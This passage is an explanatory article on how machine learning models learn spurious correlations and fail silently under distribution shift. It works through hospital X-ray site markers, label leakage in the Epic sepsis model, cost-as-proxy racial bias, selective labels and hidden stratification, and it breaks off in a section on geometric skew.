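# Spurious correlations and feedback loops in machine learning systems that fail silently when conditions change

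## What a data-driven system learns and what its guarantee assumes

Machine learning builds computer programs from recorded examples instead of rules a programmer writes. The resulting program, called a model, relies on whatever patterns in the examples help it predict an outcome. Some of those patterns hold only in the place or period the examples came from. When conditions change, the model keeps giving answers, but more of them are wrong, and the software raises no error.

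In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that stamps a small marker in the corner of the image, so the marker appears on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the others. A model that predicts pneumonia only when the marker is present is right 95% of the time. At a second hospital, where the marker appears on half of the images from ill patients and half of those from healthy patients, the same model is right only 50% of the time. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a real pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token in the corner of the X-ray.

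### Training and the held-out test

Training is a search for the rule with the lowest average error on past cases. Suppose there are N recorded cases, each with an input xᵢ (an X-ray) and an outcome yᵢ (pneumonia or not). The model f has adjustable internal numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ scores how far each prediction lies from the recorded outcome. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, writes the standard objective, empirical risk minimisation, as

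θ* = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula compares rules only by their average error, whether they use the lungs or the markers. If the shadows on the lungs are faint and a rule based on them reaches only 90% accuracy, the marker rule has the lower average error, so training favours it. The data also do not determine a single rule. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the search will find.

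A model can memorise its training cases, so developers set some examples aside and measure its accuracy on those. This *held-out test* carries a statistical guarantee. If the model gets 95% of 1,000 held-out cases right, its accuracy on further cases is very probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95% (two standard errors), provided that those cases come from the same joint distribution P(X, Y) as the held-out ones. A joint distribution specifies how often each combination of input X and outcome Y occurs, so both the proportion of patients who have pneumonia and the proportion of pneumonia patients who carry a marker must stay the same.

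The second hospital does not meet that condition. Its X-rays are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different source than the training data, while the first hospital's held-out images are *in-distribution*. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, define the "shift gap" as the accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy in the old one, which here is 50 − 95 = −45 points. A larger held-out set would shrink the 1.4-point margin but not the 45-point gap. Medical statisticians call a test on the development population internal validation, and a test on patients from another location, time or setting external validation (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

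### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data that trained a model and the data it meets in use. The usual classification starts from the two ways of factorising the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) obtains three kinds of shift by letting one factor change and holding its partner fixed.

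In *covariate shift*, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y given X) stays the same. For example, a clinic might train a model on X-rays of adults under fifty and then start admitting people in their eighties. The probability of each diagnosis given a particular X-ray is unchanged, but many of the X-rays are now of a type that was rare in the training data.

In *label shift*, also known as prior probability shift, the outcome rate P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia falls from 10% of patients in winter to 1% in summer, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same in both seasons.

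*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y given X). For example, if the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, an image that used to count as a case may no longer count. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift because the learning procedure has no access to what changed. No model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what its inputs mean, so someone has to supply new labelled examples.

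A description of a shift should state what stays fixed as well as what changes, because under label shift P(Y given X) generally changes too, by Bayes' rule. When pneumonia becomes rarer, the same ambiguous shadow is less likely to indicate it. The type of shift also depends on which inputs are considered. In both invented hospitals, half the patients are ill and half the images carry a marker, but how often the two occur together differs. If the lungs determine the diagnosis, P(Y given X) for the whole image is the same at both hospitals, so the shift is a covariate shift, and a model that used the lungs would still work. For a model that uses only the marker, the probability of pneumonia given a marker has dropped from 95% to 50%, which is concept shift.

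### What "spurious correlation" means

The marker is a *spurious feature*, an input whose link to the outcome can break when conditions change, while the shadow on the lung is a *core feature*, whose link persists. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on a spurious feature. These definitions are mostly uncontroversial, but researchers use *spurious correlation* in more than one sense and often leave it undefined.

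In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two quantities move together without one causing the other, either by coincidence or because a third factor drives both. Machine learning papers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang examined why 287 of them called a correlation spurious, and only 12 (4%) relied on causation. More common reasons were that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data (126 papers, 44%), is irrelevant to the task (104, 36%), does harm (80, 28%), or is one a human would not use (53, 18%). A paper could give more than one reason.

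*UNMASK* uses a looser definition that counts any attribute that changes the odds of a label, which would include the lung shadow as well as the marker. That is reasonable for a paper that first collects candidate attributes and then tests them causally, but it is too broad to serve as a full definition. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, discuss a similar proposal for text that treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious because context can reverse what any word implies. They extend the argument to combinations of words and show that a dataset balanced for every combination contains nothing left to learn.

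Correlations that are not causal are often the same ones that do not generalise, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) explains why. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. The correlation for "pizza" would reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza, but the correlation for "amazing" would reverse only if the word became an insult. A change of domain tends to alter how often things occur together but not the underlying mechanisms, so correlations without a mechanism behind them are more likely to break.

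Causal correlations tend to be more stable than non-causal ones, but there are exceptions in both directions. Bell and Wang give the example of tide height and night-time brightness, which have a stable but non-causal correlation. The moon governs both and neither affects the other, yet a tide forecast based on brightness might still do reasonably well. Nastl and Hardt found the same thing in survey and hospital records. In a diabetes task, they classified four of 25 features as clear causes, such as education and past smoking, and six as effects, such as hypertension and heart disease. In all five tasks where they had identified effects of the outcome, using those effects alongside the causes as predictors improved accuracy in a new domain. They also cite a causal correlation that transferred poorly. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

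Across all 16 of their tasks, models that used every available feature did better in new domains than models restricted to causes, up to error bars. Part of that result reflects a shortage of information. The lists of clear causes were short, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models confined to them did little more than predict the commoner answer. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, raise a different objection. In the income task, features on the causal list such as place of birth and race had a relation to income that changed a great deal between domains, which suggests misclassification or unrecorded common causes. They add a small simulation:

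y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all the features predicts better when s is also 1 in the test data, but a regression on x alone predicts better when s is −1. (The equation makes y depend on r, so "non-causal" is only a label here, but this doesn't affect the calculation.) If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, the squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²|b|² with all features and 1 + s²|b|² with x alone. Using x alone is therefore better only when s falls below one half, meaning that the association between r and the outcome has lost more than half its strength, so a shortcut can still look like the better choice after a mild shift.

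Language is a harder case. Joshi, Pan and He's *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a task where the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Replacing "Spielberg" doesn't change the review's verdict, but removing "not" can remove the contradiction, so even a perfect reader has to use the word. Researchers call both spurious, since a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" will often be wrong. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two using terms from causal theory. "Not" has a high probability of necessity (changing it is likely to change the label) but a low probability of sufficiency (adding it is unlikely to produce the label by itself), while the director's name is low on both.

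From here on, a spurious correlation means an association that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold where the model is used, usually because the feature has no causal link to the outcome. So the same correlation can be spurious for one user and sound for another. The marker leads to wrong predictions at the second hospital, but it would have kept working at the first as long as staff there did not change their habits. Anyone who calls a correlation spurious therefore needs to say where the model is used, which Bell and Wang find researchers rarely do.

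### Measures of performance

Most models that predict a yes-or-no outcome produce a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A model can rank patients correctly by risk even if its estimates of that risk are too high or too low, so ranking and the accuracy of the estimates are measured separately.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the illness gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With ties counted as half, the marker rule has an AUROC of 0.95 at the first invented hospital and 0.5 at the second.

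*Calibration* is the match between stated risks and observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients who each receive a risk of 20%, about 20 should be ill. AUROC does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% to recommend advanced surgery. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman's estimated risk could exceed 1%. Clinicians using the 10% threshold would then advise against advanced surgery for all of the women, including the 434 whose tumours were malignant.

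At a given threshold, the *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom the model flags, and the *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are ill. The label shift from winter to summer affects the two differently. The model below detects 80% of pneumonia cases in both seasons.

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With pneumonia | 100 | 10 |
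| Ill and flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 99 |
| False-positive rate | 90/900 = 10% | 99/990 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 8/107 = 7% |

The false-positive rate and the AUROC do not change, because both depend only on how scores are distributed within the ill and within the healthy. But the share of alerts that are genuine falls from nearly half in winter to about one in thirteen in summer. Predicted risks that were well calibrated in winter are also too high in summer. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports a measure based on precision (another name for positive predictive value) alongside AUROC.

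All of these are averages over patients, and an average can hide a small group on which the model always fails. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Researchers commonly form one group for each combination of outcome and spurious feature, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes. The first invented hospital then has 475 ill patients with a marker, 25 ill patients without one, 25 healthy patients with one and 475 healthy patients without one. The marker rule is right about all 950 patients in the two large groups and wrong about all 50 in the two small ones, so its average accuracy is 95% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

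Worst-group accuracy shows how low average accuracy could fall if the proportions of the groups changed, which the original average does not show. Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it can never fall below the lowest of them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls such a change in proportions sub-population shift, and the move to the second hospital, where each group makes up a quarter of the patients, is an example. The bound holds only if the images within each group look alike at both hospitals, and calculating it requires a record of which patients have a marker. Estimates for small groups are also rough. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, a test on 25 patients has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

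### Feedback loops and silent failure

A model in use can also create a *feedback loop*, in which its outputs affect the data later used to train or evaluate it. Suppose doctors order a confirming scan only for patients whom the model flags. A patient with pneumonia whom the model misses gets no scan and may be recorded as healthy. If so, the next round of training treats the miss as a correct answer. A model's output can also change the outcome itself, as when an alert prompts a treatment that prevents the predicted event. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* addresses the resulting evaluation problem, which is that the event rate observed after deployment is no longer the rate patients would have had without the tool.

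*Silent failure* is a loss of correctness that triggers no error, alarm or visible drop in the measures being watched. According to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when they meet unexpected inputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a more precise definition, based on the measurements that operators have in place and the normal range of each when the system works. A failure is silent if every measurement stays within its normal range, and detectable otherwise.

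The marker rule meets this definition. Out of 1,000 patients at each hospital, it flags 475 ill and 25 healthy patients at the first, and 250 ill and 250 healthy patients at the second. A dashboard that tracks the number of alerts, response time and software errors would show 500 alerts at both hospitals and no sign of a problem. Comparing the alerts with confirmed diagnoses would reveal the failure. Bajaj calls this incidental blindness, meaning that the necessary signal exists but nobody has set up the measurement. Blindness is structural when no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, as at a hospital that never confirms its diagnoses.

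It is hard to establish how common silent failures are. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents as silent, but incidents that reach courts, regulators and published post-mortems are not a random sample of failures, and they cannot include those nobody has noticed yet.

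## How misleading patterns and hidden biases enter the data

A dataset can contain misleading patterns even when every entry is correct, as with the markers on the invented hospital's X-rays. Some of these patterns are coincidences. Others arise because the feature and the outcome share a cause, an input exists only because someone already suspected the outcome, the target is a proxy for the one that matters, or only certain cases and outcomes get recorded. A held-out test exposes most coincidences, because they seldom repeat in new examples. The other patterns are as strong in the held-out examples as in the training data, so using them improves a model's test score.

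### Chance

Suppose a researcher measures p features on n people, and none of the features has anything to do with the outcome. Each will still show some correlation with it in the sample. These correlations scatter around zero roughly like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 people, so a single feature will rarely exceed 0.2. But the largest of p independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln p), so the largest correlation is about

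r_max ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

With a million features and 100 people, the formula gives 0.53, which is a little high. A more exact calculation for normally distributed data gives about 0.47. Adding people reduces r_max only slowly, since halving it takes four times as many people.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) proved a more general result in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*. Let R be the largest correlation between an unrelated outcome and any combination of s features. If the features are uncorrelated, then in large samples n·R² behaves like the sum of the s largest squares among p standard normal draws. The formula above is the case s = 1. The largest chance correlation rises quickly as more features are combined. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with a variable that correlates strongly with the best combination of four others, although it is independent of all of them.

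Fan and colleagues also give a real example, using gene activity in 90 people. They took one gene, CHRNA6, as the outcome and 47,292 other measurements as candidate predictors. A standard selection method, the LASSO, kept 25 of them, and a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. Fan and colleagues argue that this figure should be compared with the best fit that 25 predictors could reach if all 47,292 were noise. In 90 people, the best of 47,292 independent noise variables would explain about a fifth of the variance in the outcome. If each further choice explained a fifth of what remained, 25 variables would together explain more than 99%, whereas a correlation of 0.92 corresponds to 85%. This calculation is rough, because the LASSO does not search that greedily and real genes are correlated with one another. It shows that the fit is weak evidence for the 25 genes,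 though they may still be relevant.

A chance correlation looks the same as a real one of equal size. For a correlation of 0.47 in 100 people, an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of less than one in a million, because the test assumes that the researcher looked at only one feature. The warning sign is the number of features tried, which is lost when a dataset keeps only the selected ones. Google Flu Trends, for example, chose its search terms from millions of candidates. New examples from the same source usually reveal that a correlation arose by chance, provided that nobody used them to choose the features.

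### Confounding and site markers

Chance correlations shrink as a dataset grows, but adding data from a different source can introduce other misleading patterns. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted cases as pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

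The hospital is then a *confounder*, a factor that affects both how an image looks and the chance of a positive label. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from Mount Sinai and NIH, but 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' held-out images.

A neural network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same test. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital is no help. In Indiana, which had supplied no training data, it scored 0.815. Pooling the data does not appear to have made the network worse, since networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH alone scored 0.756 and 0.725 in Indiana. But the test score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well the network could recognise pneumonia.

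To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
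| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the internal test. The scores in the Indiana column fell instead, though they are less precise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

The images contained enough information to identify the hospital without a label. A second network, trained to name the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. It had learned to detect the metal token that Bell and Wang mention, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

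Someone who inspected these data would see ordinary X-rays with plausible labels. A table of pneumonia rates by hospital would show the imbalance, but not that the pixels identify the hospital, and sometimes the confounder is not recorded in the dataset. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency images with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours. A model built and used in a single hospital can therefore have the same problem.

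### Label leakage

*Label leakage* occurs when a model's inputs include consequences of the outcome it predicts, or of someone already suspecting that outcome. For example, an order for antibiotics predicts infection well because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect infection, but by then they do not need the prediction.

The Epic Sepsis Model is an unusually well-documented case. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' record software, and hundreds of them adopted the company's sepsis model. The first version was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics.

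Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

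In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the tool's lower-than-claimed accuracy to its training label. Epic, the tool's developer, had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on that label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and some of its inputs are signs that they have already recognised it.

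Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that every hospital has to tune it. It added that in live use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases but not the AUROC, which compares scores directly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model and reports a similar AUROC, 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

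Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the scores depended on clinicians having already acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and took the highest score in each stay as the model's prediction. They then repeated the calculation using only scores from before the patient met the clinical criteria for sepsis, and again using only scores from before any sign of treatment. They counted as signs of treatment any order for antibiotics or intravenous fluids, or for a blood culture or lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

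| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert carried almost no information, since about 5% of all patients had sepsis. The AUROC dropped furthest, to 0.53, when the only condition was that no blood culture had yet been ordered. A blood culture order usually means that a clinician strongly suspects sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

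The drop may also have occurred because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On that comparison, earlier and scarcer data could account for roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15. The method, which takes each patient's highest score, may also have pushed the Epic model's last AUROC below 0.5. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more scores. Neither point supports the figure of 0.87, which includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis.

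Epic responded to this study in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, saying that other organisations had found benefits in clinical use, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Those results reflect a hospital's whole response to the alerts, so they can be true even if the model ranks patients poorly before treatment. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

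A check of the records for errors would not find this leak, because the orders are real and their timestamps are correct. The records do not include the time when a clinician first suspected sepsis, so Kamran and colleagues had to infer it from the orders. The leak is also easy to overlook in an archive of completed stays, where early and late entries appear together.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to 0.80–0.90 after excluding scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The original model did worse at every site. By August 2025, 731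 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

Clinicians in that study could see the alerts, which may have influenced what they ordered. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by hiding the scores from staff at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. It did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. A precision-based measure rose under the lactate restriction, so that restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

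The overall AUROC of 0.89 has a weakness similar to that of the pooled X-rays, because much of the model's apparent skill comes from separating patients who are admitted from those who go home. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75.

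A model's measured accuracy can also depend on whether it is evaluated per hospital stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model in three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score gave an AUROC of 0.86. Checking every hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The study used the version of the model without local retraining, and similar analyses by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues gave higher AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.85.

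The second version therefore depends much less on clinicians' orders than the first, but its label still depends on them. It was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats is not recorded as a case, so no test against this label can count that patient as missed.

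### Proxy labels

Recorded sepsis is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity used for training in place of the real target. Most labels are proxies to some degree. They do the most damage when the gap between the proxy and the real target differs between groups of people.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted patients' medical costs in the following year. Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, which estimates that its models cover about 200 million people a year. Cost is easy to measure, and sicker patients generally cost more.

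The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients at the same score.

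The reason lies in the relation between illness and spending. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this reflects barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. With R for the score and Y for an outcome, the condition for an unbiased score is

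E[Y given R, Black] = E[Y given R, White]

This was roughly true when Y was cost but false when Y was illness. In the top 5% of scores, for instance, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who tested the model against its own label, cost, would therefore have found good calibration in both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health that year, which can't be known in advance. For a more realistic comparison, they trained their own models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The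 model trained on conditions was somewhat less accurate on cost, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random from patients with similar scores.

The model did not use race as an input, so no one could have found or fixed the bias by looking for a race column to remove. Finding it requires a separate measure of health and a record of each patient's race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compares candidate labels before the final model is built, and applies it to this problem with a sample of 1,024 patients. The method still needs a better label among the candidates,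 and diagnoses are imperfect labels themselves because a person has to see a doctor to receive one.

### Selection

Some datasets record the right outcome, but only for some cases. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. These are *selective labels*, outcomes recorded only for cases that someone earlier decided to act on or look at.

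The missing outcomes would matter less if the decision had depended only on information in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but sixty of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the judge notices and nobody records. If released, 10% of those sixty would miss their trial date, as would 50% of the other forty. If the judge releases only the sixty, the failure rate in the data for this type of file is 10%. If all 100 were released, it would be (6 + 20)/100 = 26%. In symbols, the data give P(Y given X, released), but a model used to make decisions about everyone should estimate P(Y given X).

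A held-out test would give the same wrong figure, because it also contains only defendants whom the judge released. The missing outcomes for detained defendants are easy to see, but the file does not show how those defendants would have behaved. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if a judge or loan officer picks good risks less accurately than a selection based on the file alone would. Retraining a model on outcomes selected by its own decisions can make the problem worse, as a later section explains.

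Selection can also mislead when every outcome is recorded, if some patients received different care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the data, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Patients with asthma had often gone straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The model had correctly learned the risk for asthmatic patients who receive intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send these patients home would have removed the treatment that made their risk low.

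The entries for these patients were accurate, and a model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better on a held-out test. The researchers caught the error because one of their methods produced readable rules, and a doctor can see that "asthma lowers risk" is the wrong guide to who needs care. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same association without making it visible, and there may have been others that were less obviously absurd.

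How often people see a doctor is another source of selection. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None has much to do with stroke, but all appear more often in the records of people who use a lot of health care. Those people are also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed and recorded. The model may underestimate the risk of people who rarely see a doctor, and the records contain little that would correct the error.

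### Hidden stratification

A single label sometimes covers several kinds of case, with no column to distinguish them. This is *hidden stratification*, and it can conceal any of the problems above. Zech and colleagues discuss the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, and many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in the NIH data show patients who already have one. A tube is easier to detect than a subtle collapse, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead.

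Suppose 80 of 100 pneumothorax images show a chest tube, and a model detects all of those but only 20% of the rest. It finds 84 of the 100 cases, which looks respectable. In an emergency department, where new patients do not yet have tubes, it would find only 20%. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the difference, but only if someone had recorded which images show tubes. Someone checking the existing labels would have no reason to record this, because "pneumothorax" is correct for both groups.

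Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal the problem either. Doctors at all hospitals insert chest tubes, so a model that relies on the tubes could score well anywhere and still miss the untreated patients for whom early diagnosis matters most. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which hospitals generally use for sicker patients.

The sepsis label similarly covers both infections that patients bring with them and infections that develop in hospital. Wong and colleagues describe those that develop in hospital as more complex and harder to predict, and think the second Epic model is probably better at predicting those that patients bring with them. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They could make that comparison because hospital records include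 the patient's location, whereas checking for chest tubes would have required someone to go back and look at the images.

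## Why training favours the misleading pattern

Training minimises average error, so it favours a spurious feature that predicts the recorded outcome better than the core feature does. But networks also rely on spurious features even when the core feature alone would give perfect predictions, which is harder to explain. Most of the explanations below date from 2020, and later work has confirmed some and revised others.

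### A worked example with two features

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill and a model sees two features of each X-ray. The core feature, a shadow on the lung, agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of patients. The spurious feature, a marker in the corner, agrees with it for 95%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two features are independent. If +1 means that a feature indicates illness and −1 that it indicates health, Bayes' rule gives

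log-odds of illness = ln(0.80/0.20) · core + ln(0.95/0.05) · marker = 1.39 · core + 2.94 · marker

Logistic regression would find these weights with enough data. The marker has the larger weight, so the prediction always matches the marker, and the shadow only affects how confident the model is. The model is 98.7% confident when the features agree and 82.6% confident when they disagree. Its accuracy is 95%, and no other rule based on these two features is more accurate at this hospital.

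At a second hospital, the marker agrees with the diagnosis only half the time. The model's accuracy there is 50%, while using the shadow alone would still give 80%. The model's average confidence is about 91%, because nothing in its input shows that the marker has stopped working. The marker is a better predictor than the shadow only when it agrees with the diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

If the shadow always matched the diagnosis, the best rule would not need the marker. Many real tasks are close to this. The shape of an animal is enough to tell a cow from a camel, but networks trained on cows in meadows and camels in deserts make mistakes when the backgrounds are swapped.

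### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks, a straight boundary on the core features predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature takes only two values and is independent of the core features given the label. They found two separate reasons why linear models still use the spurious feature.

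The first, *geometric skew*, concerns the *max-margin classifier*, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, approaches this boundary if it runs long enough on data that a straight line can separate. Equivalently, the max-margin classifier is the rule with the smallest weights that puts every training example on the correct side with a score of at least 1.

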